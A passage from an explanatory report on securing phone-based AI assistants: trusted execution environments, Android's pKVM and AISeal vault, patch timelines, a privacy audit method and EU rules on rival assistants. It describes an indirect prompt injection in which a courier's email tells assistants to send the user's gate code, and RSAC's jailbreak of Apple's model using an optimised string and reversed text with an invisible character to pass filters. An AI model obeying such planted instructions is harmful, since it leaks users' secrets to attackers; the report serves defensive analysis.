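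Their system, AgenTEE, uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, a newer extension for processors. It provides "realms", virtual machines whose memory is closed to both the operating system and the hypervisor. A realm can be as large as the available memory allows, and it can run existing software. A realm starts up like this:

1. The phone loads a publicly available program into the realm. It contains no secrets yet.
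2. The realm connects to the company that owns it and sends a signed statement of which software it is running, much as a server does for an iPhone in Private Cloud Compute.
3. The company checks the statement and sends its secrets, such as the weights or the system prompt, over an encrypted connection.
4. The agent's realm and the model's realm check each other, then exchange prompts and answers through memory that only they can read.

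Here the company checks the user's phone, so the assistant needs an internet connection when it starts, even though the model runs locally. In Private Cloud Compute, the phone checks the company's server instead.

The separate realms limit what one compromised component can reveal. If an attacker takes over the travel app, the model's weights and the agent's instructions are still in other realms. A program called the Realm Management Monitor enforces the separation. It has about 27,000 lines of code, compared with roughly 300,000 for the hypervisor, which no longer has to be trusted with the realms' secrets.

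No processor with this extension was on sale when Abdollahi and colleagues ran their tests, so they used an open-source imitation on a development board. AgenTEE took less than 5.15% longer to answer than ordinary programs on the same board, but both were slow. With a 1-billion-weight Llama model, the travel planner took 485 seconds with protection and 462 without. The prototype had no NPU or graphics processor to speed up the model. If a faster chip shortens the calculation, fixed delays such as passing messages between realms could make up a larger share of the total time.

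| | TZ-LLM | FlexServe | AgenTEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test hardware | Orange Pi 5 Plus board | NanoPC-T6 board | Radxa Rock 5B board |
| Models | Four, with 1.1 to 8 billion weights | Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion | GPT-2 Medium and Llama 3.2, with up to 1 billion |
| Attacker | Controls the normal operating system and wants the weights | Controls the kernel and wants the weights or the user's data | The operating system, or one company trying to learn another's secrets |
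| Slowdown against no protection | 1.3–4.9% in generating text | 0.57–6.29% in generating text | Under 5.15% for the whole answer |

None of these boards is a phone. All three teams exclude physical attacks, though someone with laboratory equipment might read the memory chips directly, since TrustZone doesn't encrypt their contents. The teams also exclude most side channels, such as how long an operation takes, which can leak secrets. TZ-LLM exposes to the normal operating system how much memory each group of weights needs, which may reveal the model's structure but not the weights.

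AgenTEE protects the user least, because it assumes that people trust their own phones. An app in ordinary Android passes the user's question to the agent's realm and brings back the answer, so malware that controls Android can read both.

### Protected virtual machines on Android

Recent versions of Android can already hide memory from the kernel. The Android Virtualization Framework can run a protected virtual machine, and its hypervisor, pKVM, prevents the main operating system from accessing that machine's memory. Like FlexServe, pKVM relies on two-stage translation.

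Abdollahi and colleagues object that these virtual machines lack hardware-enforced protection because their security depends on the hypervisor, pKVM. Google calls them hardware-isolated. The processor enforces the page tables, but pKVM is software and writes those tables, so a flaw in it could expose everything inside the virtual machines. Arm's realms don't depend on the hypervisor in this way, but they rely on trusted software of their own, and phones can't use them yet.

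Wu and colleagues make the more practical objection that a protected virtual machine needs its own operating system, which takes memory away from apps, and that it slows the phone slightly even when the model is idle. But it can run large programs without first making them fit in TrustZone. *FlexServe* notes that ASGARD, a 2025 research system, had already run neural networks in such a machine and given it direct access to the NPU.

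Because so much depends on pKVM, Google had it tested by Dekra, a company that certifies security products. Google's *Android’s pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software* reports that pKVM reached Level 5 of SESIP, a security standard for connected devices. The evaluation included the highest grade of vulnerability analysis and penetration testing in the Common Criteria, an international standard. Software at this grade must withstand skilled, well-funded attackers who may have inside knowledge.

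pKVM's certificate is good evidence that a malicious app would struggle to get through the hypervisor. It isn't a guarantee, since testers can miss a flaw and later versions can introduce one. The certificate covers only pKVM, so an assistant inside a virtual machine protected by it may still have badly written code, or a database that returns data to any program that queries it.

Google says it will require Android manufacturers to use isolation that meets the same standard for various security functions. That could matter more to most users than the first certificate, because phone makers have used many different trusted execution environments, and Google says many of these have a lower certification or none.

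### AISeal: one vault for data, model and agent

On 7 October 2026, Google introduced a design called Android on-device AI seal, or AISeal. Earlier that year, it had listed AISeal among the features of Android 17, for processing what it calls ambient data. Ang and Jiang (2026), in *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI*, explain that an assistant may keep a "knowledge graph" linking emails, messages and calendar events. Having so much data in one place makes the graph a better target. AISeal puts the graph in a vault, a protected virtual machine run by pKVM.

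Suppose the user asks for a summary of tomorrow's schedule. In the finished design, this happens:

1. Android passes the question to an agent inside the vault.
2. The agent looks up the appointments and related messages in a database, also inside the vault.
3. A local model, in the vault too, writes the summary.
4. Controls at the exit let the summary out to Android and hold back the data behind it.

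The kernel then never has access to the prompt, the key-value cache or the messages the agent used. This is the main advantage over TZ-LLM and FlexServe, which protect the model but receive the user's text from an exposed app.

However, one of these parts is still missing:

| Part of AISeal | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Encrypted database for personal data | Available, using Android's AppSearch as the model version; manufacturers can substitute their own |
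| Inference inside the vault | Planned, "via future integrations with AICore" |
| Agents that combine private data with inference | Part of the design, but the example above needs the planned inference |
| Controls on what leaves the vault | Part of the design; their strength will depend on the rules for each agent |

Until AICore works with the vault, an assistant that uses Gemini Nano has to take data out of the database and put it in a prompt outside the vault, where a compromised kernel could copy it. Each prompt would expose only the few appointments needed for one answer, which is better than exposing the whole database, but the kernel could collect more by copying later prompts.

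Databases, models and agents from different services can share the vault's single virtual machine, which saves memory and battery. Ang and Jiang say that internal access controls keep them from reading each other's raw data, but they all depend on those same controls. AgenTEE instead runs each part in its own virtual machine, which takes more memory but means that a flaw in one doesn't automatically endanger the rest.

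Even a finished vault couldn't hide everything from a compromised Android. The messages in the database came from a messaging app, which still keeps its own copy outside the vault. The kernel can read that copy, as it could before phones had assistants. The vault mainly protects what the assistant adds: links between apps, inferred facts, and perhaps old messages that the app has since deleted. For example, the assistant may have inferred from Anna's appointments that she is ill, a conclusion that no messaging app contains.

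The question and the final answer also pass through Android, which controls the screen and the keyboard. Malware could show the user a false summary, or pretend to be the user and ask the vault one question after another. Encryption doesn't help with this, so the vault would need a way to recognise genuine requests, or at least to detect unusual activity, such as requests for ten years of messages in a single night.

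### Samsung's encrypted storage

Samsung announced its own protection, Knox Enhanced Encrypted Protection (KEEP), in July 2025. It gives each app a separate encrypted area within the phone's secure storage, and an app can open only its own. The Personal Data Engine stores its conclusions about the user's habits there. KEEP is available on Galaxy phones and tablets with One UI 8 (Samsung's version of Android 16) or later.

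Samsung also uses Knox Vault, a physically separate environment that holds passwords, PINs and biometric data even if the main operating system is compromised. Samsung says Knox Vault further secures KEEP.

KEEP stores data, while AISeal is also meant to process it. An app that suggests when to leave for work needs the user's habits in readable form. If the app runs in ordinary Android, a compromised kernel could read them while the app is using them. KEEP is strong against another app, or against a thief who copies the encrypted storage from a locked phone. Because it is described as storage, there is less reason to expect it to protect against malware that controls the kernel while the assistant is working.

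Samsung has another measure for phones that may already be compromised. If its software detects serious tampering, it is designed to sign the phone out of the user's Samsung account. This cuts the attacker off from Samsung's cloud services and warns the owner on their other devices, but it can't protect data already copied from the phone.

### An agent inside the vault can still be fooled

All these designs keep outsiders from reading or changing the computation they protect. An indirect prompt injection can work without doing either, because the assistant itself takes in the hostile text as input.

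The courier's email from the previous section, which asks AI assistants to reply with the gate code, could work in the same way against an assistant that ran entirely in a vault like AISeal. The database would store the email in encrypted form, next to the message that contains the code. The assistant would retrieve both, and its reply to the sender would leave the vault as an ordinary answer for the mail app to send.

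The kernel may be uncompromised, the hypervisor certified, and the weights exactly as their maker published them. Attestation would also succeed, because the phone is running the right program. The phone protects the stranger's email from tampering just as it protects the rest of the user's data.

The exit controls might still catch the reply. Ang and Jiang say the controls are meant to let only "the final, intended answer" out of the vault. A rule that blocks large amounts of raw data would miss a four-digit code, so the controls would have to determine who intended the answer. They could not safely rely on the model for this, because the email has just fooled it.

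Ordinary code can do better when the task is narrow. If the user asks about a delivery date, for example, the vault could allow text to go to the screen but pass nothing to the mail app. AgentSentry's temporary policies use the same idea, but here the check would be inside the vault with the agent, where malware in Android couldn't switch it off.

Once the agent is allowed to act, much of its authority lies outside the vault that holds the model and the index. The mail app still runs in ordinary Android and is still signed in to the user's account, so a compromised kernel can send an email without involving the agent. It can also draw a fake confirmation or press "Yes" on a real one. Moving inference and data into the vault doesn't prevent any of this.

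## Who can check what a local assistant does, and how fast can a flaw be fixed?

None of the protections described so far stops every attack, so someone has to notice the attacks that succeed and fix the flaws they exploit. A company that runs an assistant on its own servers can do both there. When the model runs on phones, the evidence of attacks and the copies of the model that need fixing are spread across millions of devices.

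### What the provider can no longer see

Suppose a criminal sends the courier's email to 10,000 people, and 2,000 of them ask an assistant about their parcel. If the assistant runs on a server, the same hidden line appears in 2,000 prompts on that server. An engineer who follows up one complaint can search the logs for the line, find the other victims and block the line before the remaining 8,000 people ask.

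If the assistant runs on phones, each phone has only one copy of the malicious line, and the assistant's maker learns of the attack only if a victim complains. Many victims won't complain, because the assistant also answered their question about the parcel. An email provider may still notice 10,000 similar emails, but nobody can compare the messages when the text arrives over an end-to-end encrypted messenger.

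Even the victim's phone may hold little evidence. Google says AICore stores no record of a request or its result, so an investigator might have the email and the reply but not the prompt that connected them.

The lack of a central log is also the main benefit of a local assistant, because records that would expose a criminal would also contain everyone else's private messages. Without them, there is no central collection of prompts for a thief to copy, an employee to read or a court to demand. Apple's Private Cloud Compute doesn't keep prompts either, so much of this monitoring is also lost on a private server.

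The maker can learn some things without a log of prompts. Google says Android phones may use federated analytics, in which each phone computes a statistic from its own data and sends only the result. A server then combines the results from many phones. A phone could report how often its filter had blocked something, and the total would show a sudden rise in attacks, but only those the filter recognised. On its help page, Google mentions the method only as a way to analyse and improve features.

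In Android 17, Google can also quickly send phones new rules for detecting malicious apps as threats emerge. Software on the phone uses these rules to watch for suspicious behavior, such as an app hiding its icon and then launching from the background. The rules would probably not catch an assistant that emails a gate code to a stranger, because the assistant is a legitimate app using access that the user gave it. A similar channel for assistants would restore part of what a filter on a server does.

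### Three ways to repair a model

How a repair reaches a phone depends on who installed the model.

| | Bundled model | Gemini Nano | Apple's system model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act? | Every developer who ships the model | Google | Apple |
| How does a new model reach the phone? | With an app update, or as a new download by the app | AICore downloads it through Private Compute Services | So far, new versions have matched particular iOS releases |
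| Who repairs the filters? | The developer, if there are any | Google | Apple |
| Who repairs a faulty tool in an app? | The developer | The developer | The developer |

An attentive developer can quickly fix a model bundled with an app, without waiting for Apple or Google to change the operating system. But if the flaw is in a popular open model such as Gemma, every developer who uses it has to convert, quantise, test and release the corrected version. Some will have abandoned their apps. Users have no easy way to tell which of their apps contain the faulty model.

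AICore avoids this duplication because one download repairs the model for every app that uses it. Google gives no timetable for these updates. Some repairs, such as a change to AICore's list of approved system packages, require a full Android update. Pixel phones get security patches roughly once a month. The December patch came out on 2 December, about three weeks after a larger update. Kellen (2026), in *2026 December Pixel Update Available for Your Pixel Phone*, expected it to consist mainly of security fixes. Updates for other companies' phones depend on their makers' schedules.

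A fix for a flaw in the weights of Apple's model may have to wait for a suitable iOS release, although Apple may be able to change its filters separately.

Publishing a repair also doesn't protect a phone until the phone installs it. If half of the remaining phones install an update each week, the share still unprotected after t weeks is:

**(1/2)ᵗ**

After four weeks, one phone in 16 would still have the flaw. Among 100 million phones, that is over 6 million, and by then an attacker could have studied the repair to learn what it fixed. The weekly update rate is invented, and real users differ more, since some update the same night and others never do.

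The speed of a fix also depends on the kind of repair needed. A rule that stops the assistant from writing to unknown addresses is ordinary code that a developer can write and test quickly. Changing the model's weights may require more training and then new tests on each kind of phone, because a change that blocks one attack can also make the model worse at legitimate tasks.

### A repair that took 160 days

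RSAC reported its attack on Apple's on-device model to Apple on 15 October 2025. Apple's protections reached users in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4 on 24 March 2026, 160 days later.

The attack combined two tricks that probably differ in how hard they are to fix. The first was a string of odd-looking text, found by automatic optimisation, that made the model obey any command the attacker placed inside it, without a new search for each command. The second was to get past the filters by writing the forbidden words backwards and adding an invisible character, intended for languages such as Arabic, that made the screen display them the right way round.

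A filter can catch the second trick by putting the text into its displayed order before checking it. The first is harder to stop, because an attacker can search for another string when one is blocked. RSAC reports that Apple hardened the affected systems, which could mean it changed the model, the filters or both. iOS 26.4 included a new version of the model, so Apple may have spent some of the 160 days waiting for that release.

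A company running its assistant on a server would also have needed time for a lasting repair, but it could have blocked the invisible character for all its users in the meantime. RSAC saw no sign of real attacks, though they would have been hard to detect without a central record of prompts.

Apple fixed Rambo's Siri flaw faster. Rambo reported it on 31 July 2026, and the finished version of macOS 27 included the fix on 14 September, so it took at most 45 days. The flaw was in ordinary code that checked permissions, which is usually easier to correct than a model's behaviour. Apple was also still testing macOS 27, so it could add the fix before the public release. The flaw was arguably more urgent too, because it could unlock someone's front door rather than produce forbidden text.

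Two cases with such different circumstances don't establish how long Apple normally takes, and they provide no information about Google or developers who bundle models in their apps.

### What the phone shows its owner

If nobody at the company is watching, the user may be the only person who can notice a problem. Android already shows a permanent notice while Gemini operates an app. Google's *Stay in sync with your agent with Android Halo* previews Halo, a more general indicator planned for 2026 that shows at the top of the screen what an agent is working on. Halo is planned to work with Gemini Spark, Google's service for creating agents, and with other supported agents.

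This kind of indicator helps when the user sees an agent at work without having asked for anything. It helps less in the parcel attack, because the user has asked a question and expects the assistant to be busy.

In May 2026, Google promised a 24-hour history of assistant activity, which could help users check on an assistant afterwards. It is to appear in Android's Privacy Dashboard, the settings page that shows which apps have used the camera, location and other sensitive data. Android Authority inferred from Google's wording that the history might cover any assistant, not only Gemini.

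It is unclear whether this history has reached ordinary users. An entry for it appeared in test versions of Android 17, and Google renamed it from "Agent activity" to "AI assistant activity", according to 9to5Google's *Here’s everything new in Android 17 QPR1 Beta 2*. On 31 August, *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (Mehta, 2026) reported that the new dashboard was not out yet. Mehta also found a separate "Agents" page in the test version of QPR2, the second of Android 17's larger interim updates. The page is meant to list agents that can read information or act in apps, but it was still empty. *Android 17 QPR2 is here* (Bonggolto, 2026) reported that Google released the finished QPR2 for Pixel phones on 10 November, which may or may not have included the history.

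Google hasn't promised that the history will show what an assistant sent, or which email led it to do so. The history covers only 24 hours, so a user who becomes suspicious on Monday can't see Friday's entries.

The same test version of QPR2 added a more detailed log of data leaving Android's Private Compute Core. *New Android 17 QPR2 feature lets you peek inside* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a limited setting that records some of this data for up to three days and a detailed one that records all of it for up to 12 hours. Both stop at 100 MB. Users can download the log, so a researcher could compare it with Google's promises about what leaves the phone.

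Android's log covers only data that leaves the Private Compute Core, and the user has to turn it on before the event. If an assistant sends a gate code through an ordinary mail app, the log probably won't include it. A jealous partner who knows the passcode could also use this log, or any other that the owner can read, and Android warns that the detailed version may contain sensitive personal information.

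### An audit of the documentation

Most users will not read logs. Outside experts can't see inside every part of a closed system, but they can at least check which of a company's promises its documentation supports. Chung and Badhe (2026) developed a method for this in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*. It starts with a precisely defined feature and a list of everything the feature involves, including data sources, stored information, tools, servers, logs and updates. Anything outside the definition needs its own assessment, so a company can't improve a whole assistant's score by having only the safest component examined.

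Their method looks for six ways in which a feature can fail to protect privacy, which they call failure surfaces. The examples here are adapted to phones:

| Failure surface | Example |
|---|---|
| Access expansion | While looking for a free evening, the assistant reads the user's medical letters |
| Context assembly and collapse | Anna's private message influences a text to a colleague |
| Inference amplification | The assistant works out from appointments that Anna is ill |
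| Persistence and secondary use | A summary remains after the user deletes the original message |
| Actionable disclosure | The assistant sends the diagnosis to Ben |
| Governance drift | An update lets the assistant read voicemails, which it couldn't do when an employer approved it |

All six failures can occur when the model runs entirely on the phone. Chung and Badhe therefore treat sending data to a server as a possible contributor to any of them, not as a seventh failure.

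They then assess the feature's controls in five dimensions:

- **D1:** whether it limits the data it uses
- **D2:** whether it keeps different contexts apart and avoids unnecessary inferences
- **D3:** how it handles memory and deletion
- **D4:** how it controls tools and transfers to servers, and tells people about them
- **D5:** whether someone is accountable, users have recourse, and the company reviews changes

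Each dimension gets a level from 0 to 3. Level 0 means evidence shows that a control is missing. Level 1 means the control exists in a general form, such as a broad permission or a policy. Level 2 requires a control designed for the particular feature. Level 3 requires that the control be enforced, tested with attempts to break it, and retested after updates. If the evidence doesn't settle an important point, the result is "undetermined".

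For D4, level 1 requires only a confirmation before a declared action. Level 2 requires the phone to notify the user of tool calls, transfers to a server and the influence of sensitive sources as they happen. At level 3, separate software must also block disclosures outside the task and keep an auditable log.

Chung and Badhe applied the method to three services from phone platforms and to Microsoft Recall, a PC feature that saves snapshots of the screen and makes them searchable:

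| | D1: data | D2: context | D3: memory | D4: tools and servers | D5: accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Foundation Models | 1 | 1 | 1 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |
| Android AICore with Gemini Nano | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Microsoft Recall | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |

The first two columns are the same for all four because the documentation describes broad limits, such as which app can see a request, but not limits based on the user's task. For example, AICore can hide one app's request from another without checking whether the first app needed Anna's message.

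D4 matters most for an assistant that acts, and it is undetermined in every case. For Apple's framework, it is unclear what notice users get when the framework starts a tool. For Private Cloud Compute, it is unclear whether users learn that a request is going to a server. Apple's exported report lists such requests only afterwards, so Chung and Badhe don't accept it as evidence of advance notice. For Recall, the doubt concerns requests for information about web pages. "Undetermined" means that the documents didn't settle the matter, not that these controls are missing or fail.

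The scores are a poor basis for ranking products. Private Cloud Compute and Recall have identical scores, although Recall exists to store pictures of the screen and Apple promises that Private Cloud Compute will not keep the data from a request. Both reach level 2 for memory because Apple specifies how it avoids keeping data and Microsoft specifies what it stores and for how long.

Chung and Badhe found stronger evidence for Private Cloud Compute than the numbers alone show. Besides the public measurements of Apple's software, it includes an independent examination of the controls on preparing the servers, though that examination did not cover how the AI service behaves. They also point out that an encrypted key-value cache can remain on the system between turns of a conversation. The servers can't read it without keys from the user's device, but it still belongs on a list of what the system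 stores.

### How much weight can the audit bear?

Chung and Badhe read documents and tested no devices, so they may have missed controls that work but are undocumented, or credited documented controls that fail in practice. Level 3 was practically unattainable because it requires test evidence that the documents did not contain. The documents date from September 2026 or earlier, and the audit covers only the text-only 2025 version of Apple's framework, not the 2026 additions.

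It does not cover Siri or Gemini as complete assistants either. For example, Siri's confirmations before risky actions are outside the four definitions, so the results in D4 provide no evidence about how well those confirmations work.

Chung and Badhe both work at Google, which makes one of the four products and competes with the makers of the others. They used only public information, and their results don't obviously favour Google, since Google's AICore has two undetermined results and Apple's Private Cloud Compute has one. Their choice of cases is easier to question, because they left out Google's Private AI Compute, which has a public description and an outside review. They acknowledge that this limits comparisons between companies.

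To check whether the scoring instructions were clear, one author and a colleague at Google scored the four products separately. They agreed on 19 of 20 results, but 12 of the 20 were in dimensions where all four products got the same result, which makes the agreement less impressive. They disagreed on AICore's accountability, which the author scored at level 1 and the colleague left undetermined, and they adopted the colleague's more cautious result. Nobody outside Google scored the products in the study, and Chung and Badhe have not tried the method on a fifth product.

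They do propose tests that would produce better evidence. To test deletion, an auditor would plant made-up facts on a phone, delete them and then search every place where a copy might remain, including indexes, embeddings, summaries and caches. The score is:

**deletion score = combinations of fact and store with no copy left / combinations tested**

Ten facts and nine stores make 90 combinations. If every fact survived only in a summary, the score would be 80/90, or about 89%, yet a person could still read all ten facts. The auditor therefore has to check which copies remain as well as the score.

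Another test puts a distinctive code word in emails that the assistant is not allowed to use for the task. The assistant fails if the word, or a fact next to it, appears in an answer. If neither appears, the result is inconclusive unless the auditor can show that the tests covered the ways the assistant might have reached those emails. An auditor can do some of this work without the company's help, by watching the screen, the network traffic and changes in storage, but internal logs would provide much stronger evidence.

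### Watching many phones without reading the messages

An employer with thousands of phones could recover part of the overview that a server provides. Chung and Badhe propose that each phone report a short record when its assistant does something relevant, such as using a tool or sending data to a new recipient. The record would include the software version, the company's policy and the type of task, but no messages or screenshots. After an update, the process would go like this:

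1. Software compares phones with the new version to phones with the old one, keeping the policy, region and type of task the same.
2. It lists recipients that appear only with the new version.
3. It checks whether the user got a notice about each new route for data, and whether anyone reviewed the change.
4. A security analyst examines the cases where either is missing.

A code replaces each recipient's name and stays the same throughout one comparison. The key that produces the codes then changes, which makes it harder to follow people over time. If a hundred assistants suddenly wrote to one unknown address, the analyst could notice without reading any messages. Phones that send no records count as missing rather than safe.

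An attack on one employee would be much harder to spot, since people write to new addresses every day. A small company might get no report, because the system hides groups so small that a record could identify someone. Chung and Badhe collected no records from real phones, so nobody yet knows how many attacks such a system would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. It would also cover only phones that an organisation manages, which leaves out most private phones.

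## Who decides which assistants get system-level access?

The company that supplies a phone's operating system decides which assistants can read the screen and act in other apps, and it usually favors its own. An employer can choose which assistants run on its phones, but only from those the company has approved.

Android reserves some permissions for software that the phone's maker has signed or preinstalled. One of them, INJECT_EVENTS, lets a program send taps and keystrokes to any app. An ordinary app can request this permission, but Android ignores the request without asking the user. Google places similar restrictions on the framework Gemini uses to operate apps. On the iPhone, third-party apps can't press buttons in other apps.

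These limits are justified because a game that could inject taps could approve its own permission requests or send money from the banking app. Any program with this power becomes part of the trusted computing base for nearly all of the phone's guarantees. But the limits also determine which assistants can compete. An assistant without the vendor's privileges can ask for contacts, calendars and photos like any other app, and it can connect to a mail account over the internet, but it can't order a taxi in an app that offers it no connection.

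### The accessibility route

On Android, a third-party assistant can get much of this access through accessibility services. Once the user turns on such a service in Settings, it can read text and press buttons in almost every app. Android allows this because screen readers need to read the text, and tools for people who can't tap need to press the buttons.

Criminals have used the same route for years. Banking trojans such as Anubis and Cerberus pose as useful apps and urge the user to turn on accessibility access. They can then read what the user types and press buttons as if they were the user, and Cerberus could even copy one-time codes from Google's Authenticator app. Since Android 13, Google has made this access harder to turn on for apps from outside an app store, but malware developers have found ways to install their apps without triggering the restriction.

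Accessibility access is too broad for a legitimate assistant, and rather clumsy. It covers nearly all apps at once, whereas Gemini's framework can limit a session to the apps a task needs. An assistant using accessibility access also works on the user's screen, so the user has to wait until it finishes. Keeping rivals out of Gemini's narrower framework therefore pushes some of them towards accessibility access, which is more dangerous.

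### The Doubao phone

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, got system-level access another way, through a phone maker. In December 2025 it released a preview of its Doubao assistant on the Nubia M153, a phone from ZTE's Nubia brand. Since Nubia controls the phone's version of Android, it could give Doubao the INJECT_EVENTS permission, which no app store can grant. Doubao could then operate other apps as a person would, for example to compare prices in several shopping apps or reply to messages.

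ByteDance said that Doubao used the permission only after the user authorised it, and that other phone assistants needed this permission or accessibility access to do similar work. It also said the assistant handed control back to the user for payments and identity checks.

Within days, users reported that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, logged them out after Doubao had operated it. Tencent said it had done nothing special and that Doubao might have triggered existing security checks. Users had similar problems with Alibaba's shopping and payment apps. On 3 December ByteDance removed Doubao's ability to operate WeChat. Two days later it announced limits on using Doubao in banking and payment apps, in some games, and to collect the rewards that apps offer for activity. It also asked for clear rules instead of a blanket refusal of agents.

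The phone's maker and its user had agreed to the arrangement, but the apps' developers had not. Their reasons are hard to judge from outside. A payment company has to treat a login that looks automated as possible fraud, since many are. But Tencent and Alibaba both make AI assistants that compete with Doubao, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest product skips the advertisements along the way.

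### The European decision on Android

The European Union has begun to limit vendors' control over which assistants get system-level access. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to "gatekeepers", very large platforms through which other companies reach their customers. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give rivals the same access to its operating system's features as its own services have. According to the think tank Bruegel (2026), the European Commission is now applying this rule to AI services on Android for the first time.

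The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* reports that about 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android phone, and that the ability to act in apps and understand the user's context is "almost exclusively available to Gemini". The Commission's decision covers 11 features. For five of them, Google may require an assistant to meet privacy, security and integrity standards before it gets access.

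| Feature | What rival assistants are to get | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button | Users can open the rival from any screen | No |
| Wake word | Users can call the rival by voice, even with the display off | No |
| App data stored on the phone | One place to search data that apps have chosen to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Unprompted suggestions like those of Magic Cue | Yes |
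| Ambient data | Live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Structured integration | Functions that apps declare, such as "send a message" | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operating apps in a separate virtual window | Yes |
| System integration | Changing settings, such as turning off Bluetooth | Yes |
| System models | Access to Gemini Nano equal to that of Google's services | No |
| Models of their own | Installing a model and sharing it with other apps | No |
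| Background work | The same rules as for Google's apps | No |

The user must consent before an assistant gets any of these system-level features. Google must provide them free of charge on both its own and other manufacturers' Android phones, and can't reserve them for the default assistant.

Two rows are surprising. Rivals get a live feed from the microphone, camera and screen under the same conditions of consent and awareness as Google. This feed is among the most sensitive things a phone can offer, yet it is not one of the five restricted features. The other row, on rivals' own models, describes a change that would end Google's position as the only supplier of a shared model on many phones. An app could then call a system-wide model from another company, whether the user trusts that company more than Google or less.

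The timetable is long:

- **27 January 2026:** the Commission opened the proceedings.
- **27 April 2026:** it published draft measures for comment.
- **16 July 2026:** it adopted the decision.
- **1 February 2027:** Google must publish draft terms for certification.
- **1 May 2027:** Google must publish the final terms and start accepting applications. Each assessment may take up to four weeks.
- **1 August 2027:** the last date for nearly all the features, which are due with Android 18.
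- **1 August 2028:** the last date for letting several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

The decision is legally binding, but this type of proceeding can't lead to a fine (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). To punish Google for ignoring the decision, the Commission would have to open a separate investigation.

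Google has challenged the decision at the EU's General Court, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* quotes Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, saying the decision will "weaken vital security protections on Android". An appeal doesn't automatically suspend a Commission decision, so Google has to keep preparing for the 2027 dates unless the court orders otherwise.

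### Who certifies the rivals?

The April draft had no certification scheme. Apple, which feared similar rules for the iPhone, argued in a response on 13 May that the draft left users with only a consent screen to protect them, and that users can't understand how lasting permissions for several apps interact (Apple, 2026). It also warned that an "effectively unbounded number of apps" could receive screen contents, notifications and microphone audio.

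The final decision partly answers this objection by limiting the five restricted features to certified assistants. The Commission says independent third parties will certify assistants alongside Google. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the measures, Google still writes the detailed criteria, approves the outside certifiers, can revoke a certificate, and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause users immediate harm. The measures don't define how strong that evidence must be.

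Some of the criteria are vague too. An assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is harder to check than a list of permissions. It must also have advanced reasoning that lets it act autonomously on the user's intentions, which has little to do with safety. A simple assistant that follows fixed steps might be safer. Other kinds of services can apply through a separate process.

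*Keeping the Gate* also finds that the new criteria for Android conflict with the Commission's March 2025 decision on how iPhones must work with other companies' watches, headphones and similar devices. The Commission held then that Apple could not restrict other companies merely on the grounds that they were not Apple and so could not be trusted, because nobody can independently verify that judgement. The Android criteria include the developer's reputation and internal processes, which come close to a test of trust. According to the paper, the most likely explanation is that the Commission considers agents riskier than devices such as headphones.

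That seems a reasonable distinction. Headphones can't read an email from a stranger and then send the user's gate code to its author.

### Siri AI in the European Union

Apple has kept Siri AI off iPhones and iPads in the EU. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (8 June 2026), Apple blames regulators' "extreme interpretation" of the Digital Markets Act. Apple says that launching Siri AI there would require it to immediately give any other assistant direct access to private data and control over installed apps, without essential protections.

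Apple offered an operating-system intermediary called the Trusted System Agent, which it outlined in its May response. A rival assistant would pass its request to the agent, which would carry out what the user had authorised and block harmful actions. The rival would never get raw access to the user's data or apps. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI and introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months.

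The Commission gives a different account. Chan (2026), in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, quotes its spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that "absolutely nothing in the DMA" stops Apple from introducing new products. Regnier said that Apple had only asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other agent would have had an equal chance with iPhone users. Il Sole 24 Ore also quotes him as saying that Apple had been unable to develop solutions that met EU privacy and security standards.

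Apple and the Commission may be describing the same 18-month period differently. If Siri AI had launched on the first day and rivals had received their last features 18 months later, Apple could call this a gradual rollout and the Commission could call it an exemption. The correspondence might show how much access rivals would have had at each stage. The Commission's competition department refused to release it in response to *DMA compliance assessment of Apple's "Siri AI" and the "Trusted System Agent"*, a request made under EU rules on access to documents.

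In early December 2026 the dispute was still unresolved. Trend's *KI-Siri* (2026) reports that Siri AI is available in the EU only on Macs and the Vision Pro headset, where Apple does not count as a gatekeeper. Apple Watches lack it because they need an iPhone with Siri AI. Apple's new home display, Homeview, is not on sale in the EU for the same reason. John Ternus, Apple's chief executive since September, said in Berlin that Apple wants to make Siri AI available to everyone in a way that preserves privacy and security, but he gave no date.

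Apple withholds Siri AI exactly where it would have to give rival assistants the same privileges. This doesn't settle who is right, because a company would do the same whether it was protecting its users from unsafe rivals or its assistant from competition.

### Does each additional assistant make the phone less safe?

Vendors argue that every privileged assistant adds code, a model and a company to the trusted computing base. Siddiqui (2026), in *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*, reports Google's warning that giving outside apps such deep permissions bypasses safety guardrails in the hardware. The basic point is sound. If each assistant has a probability q of a serious failure in a year, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of n assistants fails is:

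**1 − (1 − q)ⁿ**

If q is 2%, an invented figure, the chance is 2% for one assistant and about 5.9% for three. But n is the number of assistants a user has given access to, not the number on the market. Someone who replaces Gemini with a rival still has only one, as long as Gemini loses its access. Whether the risk rises or falls then depends on which of the two is safer.

The vendor's assistant isn't automatically safer. Rambo's flaw, CVE-2026-43736, was in Siri. In the tests by Chen and colleagues described earlier, Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed planted instructions more often than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, although those tests left out the controls a finished product would have.

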